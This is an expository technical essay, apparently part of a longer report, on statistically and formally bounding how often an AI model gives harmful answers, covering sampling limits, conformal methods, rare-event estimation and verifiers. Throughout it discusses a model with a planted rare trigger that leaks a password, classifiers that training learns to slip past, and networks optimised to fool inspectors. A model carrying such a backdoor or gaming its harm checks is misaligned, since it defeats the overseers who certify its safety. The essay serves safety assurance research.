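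Text causes harm mostly through its effects on the world. The position paper *A Framework for Ensuring Robust and Reliable AI Systems* therefore requires what it calls guaranteed safe AI to have a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. For a text model, the model of effects would have to cover what people do after they read an answer.

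One way to reduce the difficulty is to require less of the model. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Paul Christiano's notion of acceptability, a condition weak enough that always requiring it would not make training much harder, but strong enough that we would be satisfied with a model that always meets it and does well on average. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is failing to do anything interesting. This leaves fewer behaviors to forbid, but someone still has to define them.

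The usual substitute for a definition is a classifier trained on human judgements of harm. But the classifier is itself a surrogate for those judgements and needs its own error bound. Keeping the limit of 1.0, suppose the classifier scores the surrogate's answers at no more than 0.7, the scores of f's answers are within 0.2 of those, and the classifier understates true harm by at most 0.2. True harm could then reach 1.1, so the earlier conclusion of safety no longer follows. Nobody can prove the bound on the classifier's error, because there is no formula for human judgement to compare the classifier with. People can only check it on samples, and f may produce answers unlike any in the sample. The risk grows if developers also train f to score well on the classifier, because training then favours answers that the classifier wrongly passes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* warns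 of the same danger when a system optimises a learned stand-in for what people want.

The objection seems right about using learned classifiers for strict claims. For a tolerant claim, even a poor classifier can be useful. If it flags at least 1% of the answers in every category of harm that f produces, the true rate of harm is at most 100 times the rate of flags. A trigger that always produces the same unflagged harmful answer would violate this condition. For a strict claim, the operator can restrict the outputs to a set small enough for people to judge in full. If a customer-service model may only choose among 200 approved replies, staff can read all 200 and list the unacceptable ones for each type of request. U is then exact, and the margin condition applies to the choice of reply, but the model can no longer write anything new.

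## How much can test samples prove about disagreement?

A tolerant claim needs only an upper limit on how often f and g disagree. The inspectors can get one by running both models on prompts drawn from 𝒟 and counting the disagreements. In the best case, they draw n independent prompts and find none. If the true disagreement rate is q, that happens with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. By the usual convention, they rule out every q for which this probability is below 5%. The largest q that remains satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so

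$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 is ln 20 (2.996) rounded up. The confidence is 95% because, if the true disagreement rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no disagreements.

| Upper limit on disagreement | Agreements needed, 95% confidence | Agreements needed, 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |
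| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 691 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 6.9 billion |

Lowering the limit on the disagreement rate takes far more additional comparisons than raising confidence in the same limit. At 100 comparisons a second, three billion would take about 347 days, and a single disagreement would invalidate the result.

The inspectors need the third row, because the cue in the running example occurs once in 100 million prompts. A sample of 300 million prompts has a 95% chance of containing the cue, so a test large enough to push the limit down to the cue's frequency would probably include it. That test would also run f 300 million times. If none of f's answers were harmful, the inspectors could put the same limit on f's rate of harmful answers without a surrogate. So for a yes-or-no property under a fixed distribution, sampled agreement with g can't give a tighter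 limit on f than sampling f itself. A surrogate helps more when the output is a number and a safety margin can absorb the error, as in Geng and colleagues' control tasks. To get below the sampling limit with fewer runs, the inspectors would need a method that estimates rare failures without waiting for them to appear in a sample.

### When some outputs disagree

If k of the n prompts produce a disagreement, the exact upper limit u is the rate at which k or fewer disagreements would have only a 5% chance:

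$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05 .$$

This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit. For large n it is about 3.0/n with no disagreements, 4.7/n with one, 17/n with ten and 118/n with 100. A measured agreement of 99.99% can therefore support quite different claims, depending on the sample size. One disagreement in 10,000 prompts gives a limit of 0.047%, nearly five times the measured disagreement rate, while 100 in a million gives a limit of 0.012%.

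Clopper–Pearson works only for yes-or-no outcomes. If the difference D between the two outputs can take any value from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits its true average. With confidence 1 − α,

$$\mathbb{E}[D] \;\le\; \bar{D} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where D̄ is the average in the sample. The square root makes this a poor tool for rare disagreements. With a million samples and no difference in any of them, the 95% limit is 0.0012, about 400 times the limit that the zero-failure formula gives for a yes-or-no outcome. Bernstein bounds do better when the differences vary little. One version uses the sample variance V:

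$$\mathbb{E}[D] \;\le\; \bar{D} + \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)} .$$

In the same case V is zero, and the limit falls to 0.0000086. Engineers have applied Bernstein bounds to simplified models in aviation.

### What voids the limit

All of these limits assume that nobody used the test prompts to build or choose the surrogate. Suppose a team fits K surrogates, tests them all on the same n prompts and keeps one that never disagreed with f. A surrogate with disagreement rate q passes by luck with probability at most e^(−qn), so the chance that any surrogate that bad passes is at most Ke^(−qn). Setting this equal to α gives

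$$q_{\max} = \frac{\ln(K/\alpha)}{n} .$$

At 95% confidence, choosing among 1,000 candidates raises the limit from 3/n to 9.9/n, and choosing among a million raises it to 16.8/n, so the limit grows slowly with the number of candidates.

K is much larger if the builder trains the surrogate on the test prompts, because K is then the number of models that training could have produced. This favours very simple surrogates. There are about 10⁵⁷ decision trees with two possible classes and 15 two-way tests, each chosen from a list of 1,000 that the builder fixed in advance, so ln(K/0.05) is about 134. If one of these trees matches f on all of a million training prompts, its disagreement rate is at most about 0.013%, even though the builder used those prompts to grow it. For a student network with 100 million 16-bit parameters, ln K is about 1.1 billion and the same million prompts give a vacuous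 bound, so its builder has to test on fresh prompts.

The limit also doesn't hold if the samples depend on each other. Suppose 3,000 test prompts come from 30 conversations, and the simplified model and the network tend to agree on all the prompts in a conversation or disagree on all of them. The test is then closer to 30 samples than to 3,000. If they always do this, the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%. As described earlier, the limit can also rise by a factor of M if a change in the input distribution makes some prompts M times as common.

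### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses a surrogate's errors on held-out cases to set a margin for its next prediction. In *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020) apply this method to simulated vehicles, aircraft and medical devices. Their δ-surrogate meets the universal claim with an error limit of δ, but they note that such models can be hard to obtain. Their (δ, ε)-probabilistic surrogate meets only the probabilistic claim, staying within δ of the original with probability at least 1 − ε.

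To build one, they run the simulator on randomly drawn settings, fit g to half of the runs and compute the absolute errors of g on the other half. If that half contains m runs, they sort the m errors and take as δ the one in position

$$k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil ,$$

counting from the smallest. This works because the error on a new run is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of g. A poor surrogate simply gets a wide margin.

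Fan and colleagues then subtract δ from the lowest output of g over a region of settings, much as Li and colleagues did with λ*. If the result is above zero, they label the region safe with probability at least 1 − ε. If the highest output plus δ is below zero, they label it unsafe. Otherwise they split the region and repeat the test. At ε = 0.05, with 100 simulations per region, they classed 77% of the settings of a lane-keeping system as safe and 22% as unsafe, and left 0.8% undecided. For an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, they classed only 4% as safe. They also report results for a blood-glucose simulator with ten simulations per region, which appears to be too few. Only half of the ten provide held-out errors, and the formula requires the sixth smallest error, which doesn't exist when there are only five. A finite margin at 95% needs at least 19 held-out errors.

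Conformal methods need few samples because their guarantee is weaker than the zero-failure one. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tunes warning systems for drivers and robots to miss at most a share ε of dangerous situations. A simulator predicts what will happen next, and a surrogate safety score rates how safe the predicted outcome is. In the simplest case, the designer scores 19 dangerous situations and sets the system to warn at or below the highest of those scores. The system misses a new dangerous situation only if it scores higher than all 19, which has a one in 20 chance of happening. To prove with 95% confidence that a fixed warning system misses at most 5% of dangerous situations, the designer would need to test it on 59 of them without a miss.

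The 5% in the conformal case is an average over the sets of 19 situations the designer might have collected. For a particular set, the true miss rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Luo and colleagues also point out that failures may be correlated. They think the guarantee is better suited to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, than to a company with a large fleet. An operator with a million copies of one text model is in the same position as that company.

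### Using the surrogate only where it is good enough

An operator can avoid part of the transfer from g to f by answering with g wherever g is good enough. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) tested this on 35 data sets in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. In the main experiment, f is a random forest of 1,500 trees and g is a single decision tree. Both use a network's training settings to predict its accuracy. An input counts as safe if g's error exceeds f's by no more than a chosen tolerance. This meaning of "safe" is narrow, because an input can count as safe even when g repeats a bad mistake made by f. According to the paper, the method also works with other yes-or-no labels, including agreement between f and g.

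Before f or g runs, a third model, the gate, scores how likely g is to be safe on the input. Inputs that score above a threshold go to g, and the rest go to f. Uddin and colleagues set the threshold on about 300 held-out records. They choose the lowest threshold at which the Clopper–Pearson limit on the unsafe share of inputs sent to g is no higher than a target. They claim that the true share exceeds the target with probability at most 10%.

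With a 20% target for the share of unsafe inputs and a tolerance of two units of error, the gate sent 66% of inputs to g, and on average 12% of those were unsafe. The gate sent 24% at a tolerance of half a unit, and almost none when g had to be at least as accurate as f. The measured share of unsafe inputs exceeded the 20% target in 8 of the 66 cases where the gate sent anything to g, or 12%, close to the promised 10%. The share exceeded a 10% target in 7 of 34 cases, or 21%, and a 5% target in 36% of cases. Uddin and colleagues attribute the higher rates to borderline cases with few calibration records.

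These figures do not contradict the formal guarantee, because it counts a refusal to use g as a success. On that count, there were 7 failures in 210 combinations of data set and tolerance, or about 3%. Some of the failures may also be noise from small test sets. But an operator who has received a certificate wants to know how often issued certificates are wrong, and at the 10% target about a fifth appeared to be.

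A more serious problem is that the proof doesn't correct for testing multiple thresholds. The algorithm starts with the threshold that sends every input to g and raises it until some threshold passes. Uddin and colleagues say no correction is needed because this is fixed-sequence testing. However, *Learn then Test* (2021) defines that procedure as continuing only while each test passes. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) likewise puts the settings most likely to be safe first and stops at the first failure. The routing algorithm starts from the other end and continues after failures. If the true share of unsafe inputs were just above the target at every threshold, each threshold would have up to a 10% chance of passing by luck, and the algorithm would accept the first one that did. With ten independent tests, the chance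 of a false pass could reach 65%. The thresholds share data, so the real figure would be lower, but the proof doesn't show that it stays within 10%.

A router could fix this simply by starting with a strict threshold and loosening it until a test fails. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) does this with sets of recommendations, starting with small sets that are sure to meet the target and enlarging them. For a 5% target at 90% confidence, the router's first threshold would have to leave at least 45 calibration records, because no threshold can pass with fewer.

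Uddin and colleagues also compared the gate with ordinary conformal regression, which predicts how much worse g will be, adds a margin and uses g wherever the total is within the tolerance. At the 20% target, this failed in 56% of cases, and a more flexible regression model failed in 72%. The margin is valid on average over all inputs, but the router uses g only where the prediction is low, and a disproportionate number of those predictions are too low.

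### When a search chooses the input

The same problem becomes much worse when someone uses a surrogate to search for the best of many options. Ma and Zhao study this in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, which covers design search in chemistry, materials science and machine learning. There f is a candidate's true value, which only an expensive experiment can reveal, and g is a model that predicts it. The designer draws N candidates, picks the one with the highest prediction and may never test the others.

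Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an almost perfect R² and still lead a designer to pick the worst possible candidate. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates have a true value of 1 and the other half have a true value of 0. The surrogate predicts every value correctly, except that it assigns 1.1 to one candidate whose true value is 0. Its R² is 0.9995, yet the designer picks that candidate because it has the highest predicted value. Conversely, a surrogate that multiplies every true value by 100 has a very poor R², but the designer who uses it always picks the best candidate.

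Now let p be the share of candidates that g overrates by more than some tolerance. The pick can be one of these only if at least one of the N candidates is, so

$$\Pr[\text{pick is overrated}] \;\le\; 1 - (1-p)^N .$$

If a simplified model overrates each candidate independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N candidates is overrated is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 63% for p = 0.001 and N = 1,000. The chance that the top-scoring candidate is overrated can't exceed this, and it reaches this limit when every overrated candidate scores higher than all the others. Even if the model's errors average zero, the top-scoring candidate will be overrated on average. If 1,000 candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average. Ma and Zhao show that this excess grows no faster than the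 square root of ln N.

Controlling the failure rate of picks takes far fewer experiments if the designer tests the picks themselves rather than random candidates. Suppose the designer wants at most 1% of picks from pools of 100 to be overrated. A random audit has to show that p is below about one in 10,000, which takes roughly 30,000 experiments without a failure. If the designer instead repeats the whole search on fresh pools and tests only the picks, about 300 tests without a failure give the same assurance at 95% confidence. This reduces the number of experiments by a factor of N, the pool size.

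The audit that needs fewer experiments shows only that picks are rarely overrated, not that they are close to the best in their pools. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, any audit needs at least about N/ρ experiments to show that picks are close to the best, where ρ is the tolerated failure rate. For safety, the guarantee that picks are rarely overrated is usually the relevant one. If a high score means "safe", an overrated pick is more hazardous than the surrogate predicts, which matters more than missing an even safer option.

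Ma and Zhao ran experiments on three design tasks for which they knew every true value, including one with 15,625 network architectures. They fitted 432 surrogates from six model families, some on representative data and some only on the worse half of the candidates. They then measured how much value each surrogate lost when it failed to pick the best of 100 candidates. The rank correlation between this loss and R² ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across the six combinations of task and training data. They also tested an audit that measures how often a fresh random candidate clearly beats the surrogate's pick. The audit's rank correlation with the loss ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, and from 0.80 to 0.94 with only 120 rounds of auditing. Ma and Zhao acknowledge that these correlations are high partly because the audit simulates the search whose outcome it predicts.

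Two linear surrogates, built by the same recipe for the same task, had similar error rates on random candidates, overrating 24.7% and 25.2% of them. But when they picked from pools of 1,000, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did. The distance between a linear model's top picks and its training data predicted which fits would fail, but it gave no usable signal for boosted trees.

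Conformal margins failed in the same way. Ma and Zhao used 120 tested candidates to set a lower limit on true value that should fail at most 20% of the time. On random candidates, it failed 12% to 23% of the time. On picks from pools of 100, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 99% depending on the surrogate. When they instead tested 120 picks and used the 12th lowest true value as the limit, it failed on 4% to 15% of later picks. The experiment code was not yet public when the paper appeared, so outsiders could not easily check these numbers, although the theorems do not depend on them.

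When the candidate distribution drifts, the formal limit on an audited surrogate's failure rate rises by Nβ, where β is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. With pools of 100, a distance of 0.033 is enough to make the limit too high to guarantee anything. In practice the old limits held at larger distances, and failures first exceeded 20% at a distance of about 0.2. Fresh audits under the new distribution restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. Those audits have to use real experiments. In a two-candidate example by Ma and Zhao, a designer who counts the surrogate's predictions as measurements certifies the wrong candidate with probability one.

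### From design search to attackers

The ceiling of 1 − (1 − p)^N also applies beyond design search, to anyone who chooses among N independent draws from 𝒟, because its proof does not depend on how they choose or what they know. If one prompt in 100 million triggers a harmful answer, an attacker who draws a million prompts from ordinary use and keeps the most harmful result has at most a 1% chance of success. With 100 million draws, the ceiling is 63%. An attacker who can recognise a harmful answer reaches the ceiling by running f on every prompt drawn.

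But attackers can also write their own prompts, and an attacker who knows the trigger needs only one attempt. The theorem does not cover this case, because in Ma and Zhao's main setting the candidates come from a distribution the auditor can sample.

The smaller audit also works well for an optimiser that the operator controls. Suppose the operator uses g to choose the safest-looking of 1,000 possible system prompts, the standing instructions that f receives before each conversation. The operator can repeat the procedure on 300 fresh pools and test f with the prompt chosen from each. If a program instead improves a prompt step by step, with no fixed pool, each complete run from a random start counts as one sample. If 300 independent runs produce no failures, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is at most 1%. This bound no longer holds if the operator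 retrains f or g or changes the program.

The operator has no such procedure to repeat for an outside attacker. The operator can hire testers or run known attack programs, but 300 failed runs of one program put an upper bound only on that program's success rate. Attackers can also change their method after the audit and share whatever works. If the attack program uses g to look for harmful prompts and g omits a trigger, g can't guide the search toward that trigger, so the program's failures are no evidence about what happens when somebody types it.

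## Can failures too rare to sample still be estimated?

Low-probability estimation is the problem of estimating how often a network produces a specified kind of output when the true rate is too low to show up in a random sample. With f, 𝒟 and U as before, the unknown quantity is

$$p = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x) \in U].$$

Suppose the inspectors run f on 65,536 prompts and see no harmful answer. That result is more than 99.999% likely whether p is one in 10¹⁰ or one in 10²⁰, and the 3/n limit is about one in 22,000 in both cases. Yet over a trillion prompts, a rate of one in 10¹⁰ would produce about 100 harmful answers, while a rate of one in 10²⁰ would almost certainly produce none.

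Wu and Hilton tested estimates of rare-event rates against measured rates. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random English words or hexadecimal characters, whose tokens are mostly independent of each other. The rare event was a particular token getting the model's highest score for the next position. They ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs to measure the true rates, then picked 256 target tokens with rates between one in 10⁹ and one in 10⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ (65,536) times, too few to expect even one occurrence of the most common target.

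### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is the reweighting method mentioned earlier, with inputs drawn from a distribution 𝒟′ that makes the event common:

$$p = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}'}\left[\frac{\mathcal{D}(x)}{\mathcal{D}'(x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}[f(x) \in U]\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. If the inspectors knew the cue that occurs in one in 100 million prompts, they could put it in half of theirs. Each prompt with the cue would then be 50 million times as common as under 𝒟, so it would get a weight of one 50-millionth. A thousand prompts would give about 500 harmful answers, and the weighted average would be 500 × 0.00000002 / 1,000, or one in 100 million.

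The inspectors don't know the cue, so they have to search for it. In the simpler of Wu and Hilton's two versions, gradients show how much each token at each position tends to raise the target's score. If sᵢ(xᵢ) is that effect for token xᵢ at position i, the token's new probability is proportional to

$$\mathcal{D}_i(x_i) \cdot e^{s_i(x_i)/T},$$

where a smaller T favours the helpful tokens more strongly. The program draws inputs with these probabilities, recalculates the effects and repeats. It treats positions separately, so it can miss a target that scores highly only when, say, the last two tokens are the same. The other version therefore scores whole inputs. It takes a random walk that changes one token at a time and accepts or rejects each change, so that in the long run it visits inputs in proportion to their probability under 𝒟 times e^(score/T). Wu and Hilton adapted the rule for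 proposing changes from a program that writes jailbreaks.

If the search never reaches an input that causes the behaviour, the estimate is zero. That zero cannot give a general upper limit below 3/n, because the probabilities under 𝒟′ must still sum to one. Making some inputs more likely therefore makes others less likely, and the failures may be among those.

Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function, and nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. But if we treat the hash as random, we can estimate the probability of a particular output at one in 2²⁵⁶ without finding an input that produces it.

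### Activation extrapolation

Activation extrapolation fits a simple distribution to the network's internal activations and reads the rare event's probability off its tail. Wu and Hilton's main version uses the activation vector in the last layer, just before the model turns it into token scores. The steps are:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the vector for each.
2. Choose a direction that favours the target token, and split each vector into a part a along that direction and a remainder b, so that a and b are uncorrelated.
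3. Pair every a with every b, including parts from different inputs, and calculate the share of these n² artificial vectors for which the target token scores highest.

With 65,536 runs there are about 4.3 billion pairs. Suppose the target wins only when a and b are both extreme, and each is extreme on one input in 10,000. Each would be extreme in about six or seven runs, probably never in the same run, but the pairs would still let us estimate the target's chance of winning at about one in 100 million.

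That estimate is right if a and b are independent, but they can be uncorrelated without being independent. If b were extreme on 1% of the inputs where a is extreme, the true rate would be one in a million, 100 times the estimate. The runs would still have a 94% chance of including no input where both are extreme.

Wu and Hilton also tried a cruder method, which fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The two importance-sampling methods did better than the pairing method. The normal distribution did worst, barely improving on the best single estimate applied to every target. The simpler search did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in larger models.

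This ranking depends on how they scored errors. If p̂ is the estimate, the penalty was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1 .$$

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. An estimate of zero would receive an infinite penalty, so before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula that replaces zeros with small positive numbers. They fitted the formula to the true rates of other target tokens, but nobody would have such rates for a real danger.

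### Multilevel splitting

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) score errors without that correction and test another estimator on the same models and range of probabilities. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. If s measures how close the model is to the event, and L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K are rising thresholds, with the event itself at L_K, then

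$$p = \Pr[s \ge L_1] \cdot \Pr[s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1] \cdots \Pr[s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}].$$

If each of eight stages has a one in ten chance of success, the chance of succeeding at all eight is one in 100 million, but a thousand samples at each stage would contain about 100 successes.

Parulekar and Liu apply this to activations because activations, unlike text, can be changed in small steps. They fit a distribution to last-layer activations from ordinary inputs and draw artificial vectors from it. For each vector, s is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. They discard the vectors whose s falls below a threshold, copy the rest and move the copies by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s back below the threshold. They repeat this with higher thresholds until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply the fractions kept in each round to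 estimate how often the target token would score highest.

Their penalty for an estimate p̂ is proportional to

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t + c)^{\alpha}}\, dt ,$$

where the tiny constant c keeps the penalty finite when p̂ is zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, being ten times too low costs about the same as being ten times too high. Splitting then did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, which nearly reproduces Wu and Hilton's penalty, the pairing method beat splitting because its errors are mostly overestimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets. Wu and Hilton's correction had hidden those zeros, which probably explains much of the difference between the two rankings.

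The pairing method tended to overestimate on these models, so an inspector who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm might prefer it. But it might not overestimate on another network, so its estimates can't be treated as upper bounds. Individual errors were also large. Parulekar and Liu report spreads of 0.6 to 3.1 across target tokens, apparently in powers of ten, which would be factors of about four to more than 1,000.

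Checking estimators gets harder as events get rarer. At a true rate of one in 10⁹, even 4.3 billion runs contain only about four occurrences, so the reference value has a standard error of about 48% of its value. The experiments also cover only single tokens. Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to whole answers, using a version of the model steered towards unsafe output, but they estimate the risk for one given prompt at a time, so the inspectors would first have to suspect the prompt that contains the cue.

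### Deducing the rate from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to deduce a network's behaviour from its weights instead of extrapolating from samples. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent. The catastrophe then has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, so observing it directly would take about that many samples, but measuring the three conditions separately would take roughly three million. A million samples would still have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million condition altogether. Measuring each condition to within about 10% would take 100 million samples, still ten billion times fewer than direct observation.

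These estimates depend on the conditions being independent. A former researcher at the centre, writing on LessWrong, objects that correlations between such conditions often come from the inputs rather than the network. Suppose the network misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a failure rate of eight in a trillion. If each property made the next one 100 times as likely, the rate would be 10,000 times higher, and no analysis of the weights would reveal the correlation.

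The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that facts about inputs have to come from samples, but argues that this is safer than sampling the network's behaviour, because training may have optimised the network to fool people, whereas nothing has optimised nature to do so. This answers the worry about deception, but a sample too small to contain a rare combination of input features still can't show how common that combination is.

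The centre conjectures that deduction can always do at least as well as sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. Let f_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is the input to average over and c is a randomly chosen context, which works like a choice of question. Roughly, the principle holds that for every kind of network there is an estimator, Est, and for every θ a short explanation π of the network's structure, such that in about the time of N runs

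$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathrm{Est}(\theta, \pi, c) - \mathbb{E}_x[f_\theta(c, x)]\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, f_\theta(c, x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average squared error of N random samples. Without c, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not defined formally. Informally, it means that the estimator must not assume unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. Suppose it is estimating the average output of a function that takes n bits and outputs 0 or 1. It starts with an estimate of zero, then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Unless the function's structure gives a reason to expect more 1s, its new estimate must be 100/2ⁿ, whereas sampling would give 1.

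Even if the principle is true, it guarantees little about rare events. For an event of probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), and an estimator that always outputs zero has a squared error of p². That error meets the standard whenever p is below about 1/N, which is where sampling fails. The centre hopes that an estimator that matches sampling everywhere will far outperform it on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

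### Random networks and trained ones

In May 2026 the centre published its main result so far, a method for estimating the average output of an MLP without running it on any input. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from normally distributed inputs and calculate how each layer changes the distribution of activations. They describe each distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances, followed by terms that measure departures from a normal distribution. Keeping more terms makes the calculation slower but, in wide networks, more accurate.

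For a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. Wu and colleagues tested it by estimating how often an output crossed a high threshold in networks 256 neurons wide. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities as low as about one in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than one in 5,695. The method outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. It works less well in deeper networks, and the current code is often slower than sampling even when it needs fewer arithmetic operations.

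All of these networks are untrained and have random weights. The theorem bounds the average error over those random weights, so it doesn't cover a particular trained network or one that an attacker has altered. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method tracks the simplest departures from a normal distribution, while training can make specific complicated ones important. A planted trigger that responds only to a particular combination of tokens would likely create one of these complicated departures.

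Progress on trained networks is limited. In the 2025 *ARC progress update*, Eric Neyman reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained. He did not expect the cumulant method to work even there. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that the Alignment Research Center does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of learned structure, and calls continued failure to find good small examples a potential "huge red flag". The centre's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, but again for random networks. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, also accepts entries that use plain sampling.

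Estimating rare failures may be harder for inspectors who receive only a finished network. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, analysing them would not help. The centre therefore plans to record structure as it forms during training, which requires access that outside inspectors may not have.

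### An estimate without an upper bound

A fitted distribution of activations is a surrogate, so a conclusion about it carries over to f only with a limit on how far it differs from the true distribution. As with Hashemi and colleagues' simulator, the true probability can exceed the fitted one by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. To show that p is below one in 100 million, the inspectors would need to show that this distance is also below one in 100 million. Doing so from samples alone would take at least the 300 million runs they were trying to avoid. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe their method as risk estimation, not certification. They traced some severe underestimates on hexadecimal inputs to a poor fit in the tail. The fitted distribution can also include activations that no text produces.

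Both last-layer methods can miss a planted trigger because they use only the activations from sampled prompts and the final step that converts activations into scores. Suppose f has a trigger in its earlier layers, and a second network without the trigger has the same final step and the same activations on every sampled prompt. Each method then gives the two networks the same estimate, although f leaks the password whenever the cue appears.

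Importance sampling can guarantee a lower bound on p, the behaviour's probability, but not an upper bound. Before any fitted correction, its estimates are never negative and in principle average out to p. By Markov's inequality, an estimate therefore has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20p. For example, an estimate of one in a million supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that p is at least one in 20 million.

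Researchers in the programme reply that developers can train against an estimate without knowing its error. Ordinary training may never encounter a very rare failure, in which case it gives the network no training signal against it. If a program can calculate how the estimated probability of failure changes with each weight, gradient descent can lower the estimate without an example of the failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers find harmful inputs and train on them. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, despite its weaker results, because it could make failures less likely even when no search has found them.

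Wu and colleagues showed in a small case that a student network can be trained to match a teacher by minimising a deduced estimate of their mismatch instead of a sampled one. The teacher was a random network 16 neurons wide, and the student was 8 neurons wide. This method was slightly less efficient than ordinary distillation, perhaps because the student's weights stop being random as it learns.

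An estimate used for training only has to fall when the true danger falls, which is a weaker requirement than being an upper bound. But training against the estimate, like training against a learned classifier of harm, also favours errors that make the estimate too low. The former researcher at the centre doubts that the estimates would be reliable enough to withstand this. A low estimate at the end of such training is also poor evidence of safety, because the developers have selected the network for having a low estimate.

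Some triggers are so rare that even a perfect estimate of the probability of failure would be too small to guide training. In an example from Paul Christiano, a network behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number far too large to factorise with present methods. Random guessing would produce a factor less than once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Neyman responds that the input distribution would have to be flexible enough to include prompts that nobody can yet compute, but knows of no proposed method for doing that.

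## Can software prove a bound on the difference for every input?

For some networks, programs called verifiers can prove that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in C, including any input that contains an unknown trigger. A verifier takes a region of inputs, such as a range for each input number, and calculates limits that the output can't exceed anywhere in that region.

Many verifiers are designed for networks that use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs max(0, z), so it turns a negative number into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. If we know the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is a linear function, which is easy to bound. But the signs can change within the region, which makes the network harder to bound.

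### Intervals, lines and cases

Let the original be f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2. It rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Let the surrogate be the straight line g(x) = x/2. The largest difference between them is 0.5, at x = 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks a lower and an upper bound through every step of the calculation. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so f lies between −1 and 2. Since g lies between 0 and 1, the difference lies between −2 and 2. The bound of 2 is correct but four times as large as necessary, because it combines the value of f's first term at x = 2 with the value of the surrogate g at x = 0. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make such "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

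Splitting the region at x = 1 lowers the bound to 1.5. Interval arithmetic puts the difference between −0.5 and 1 for x between 0 and 1, and between −1 and 1.5 for x between 1 and 2. Neither ReLU's input changes sign within either half, so we can also treat the functions as linear there and cancel terms before computing the bounds. The difference is x − x/2 = x/2 on the left half and 1 − x/2 on the right. Both lie between 0 and 0.5, which proves the true bound of 0.5.

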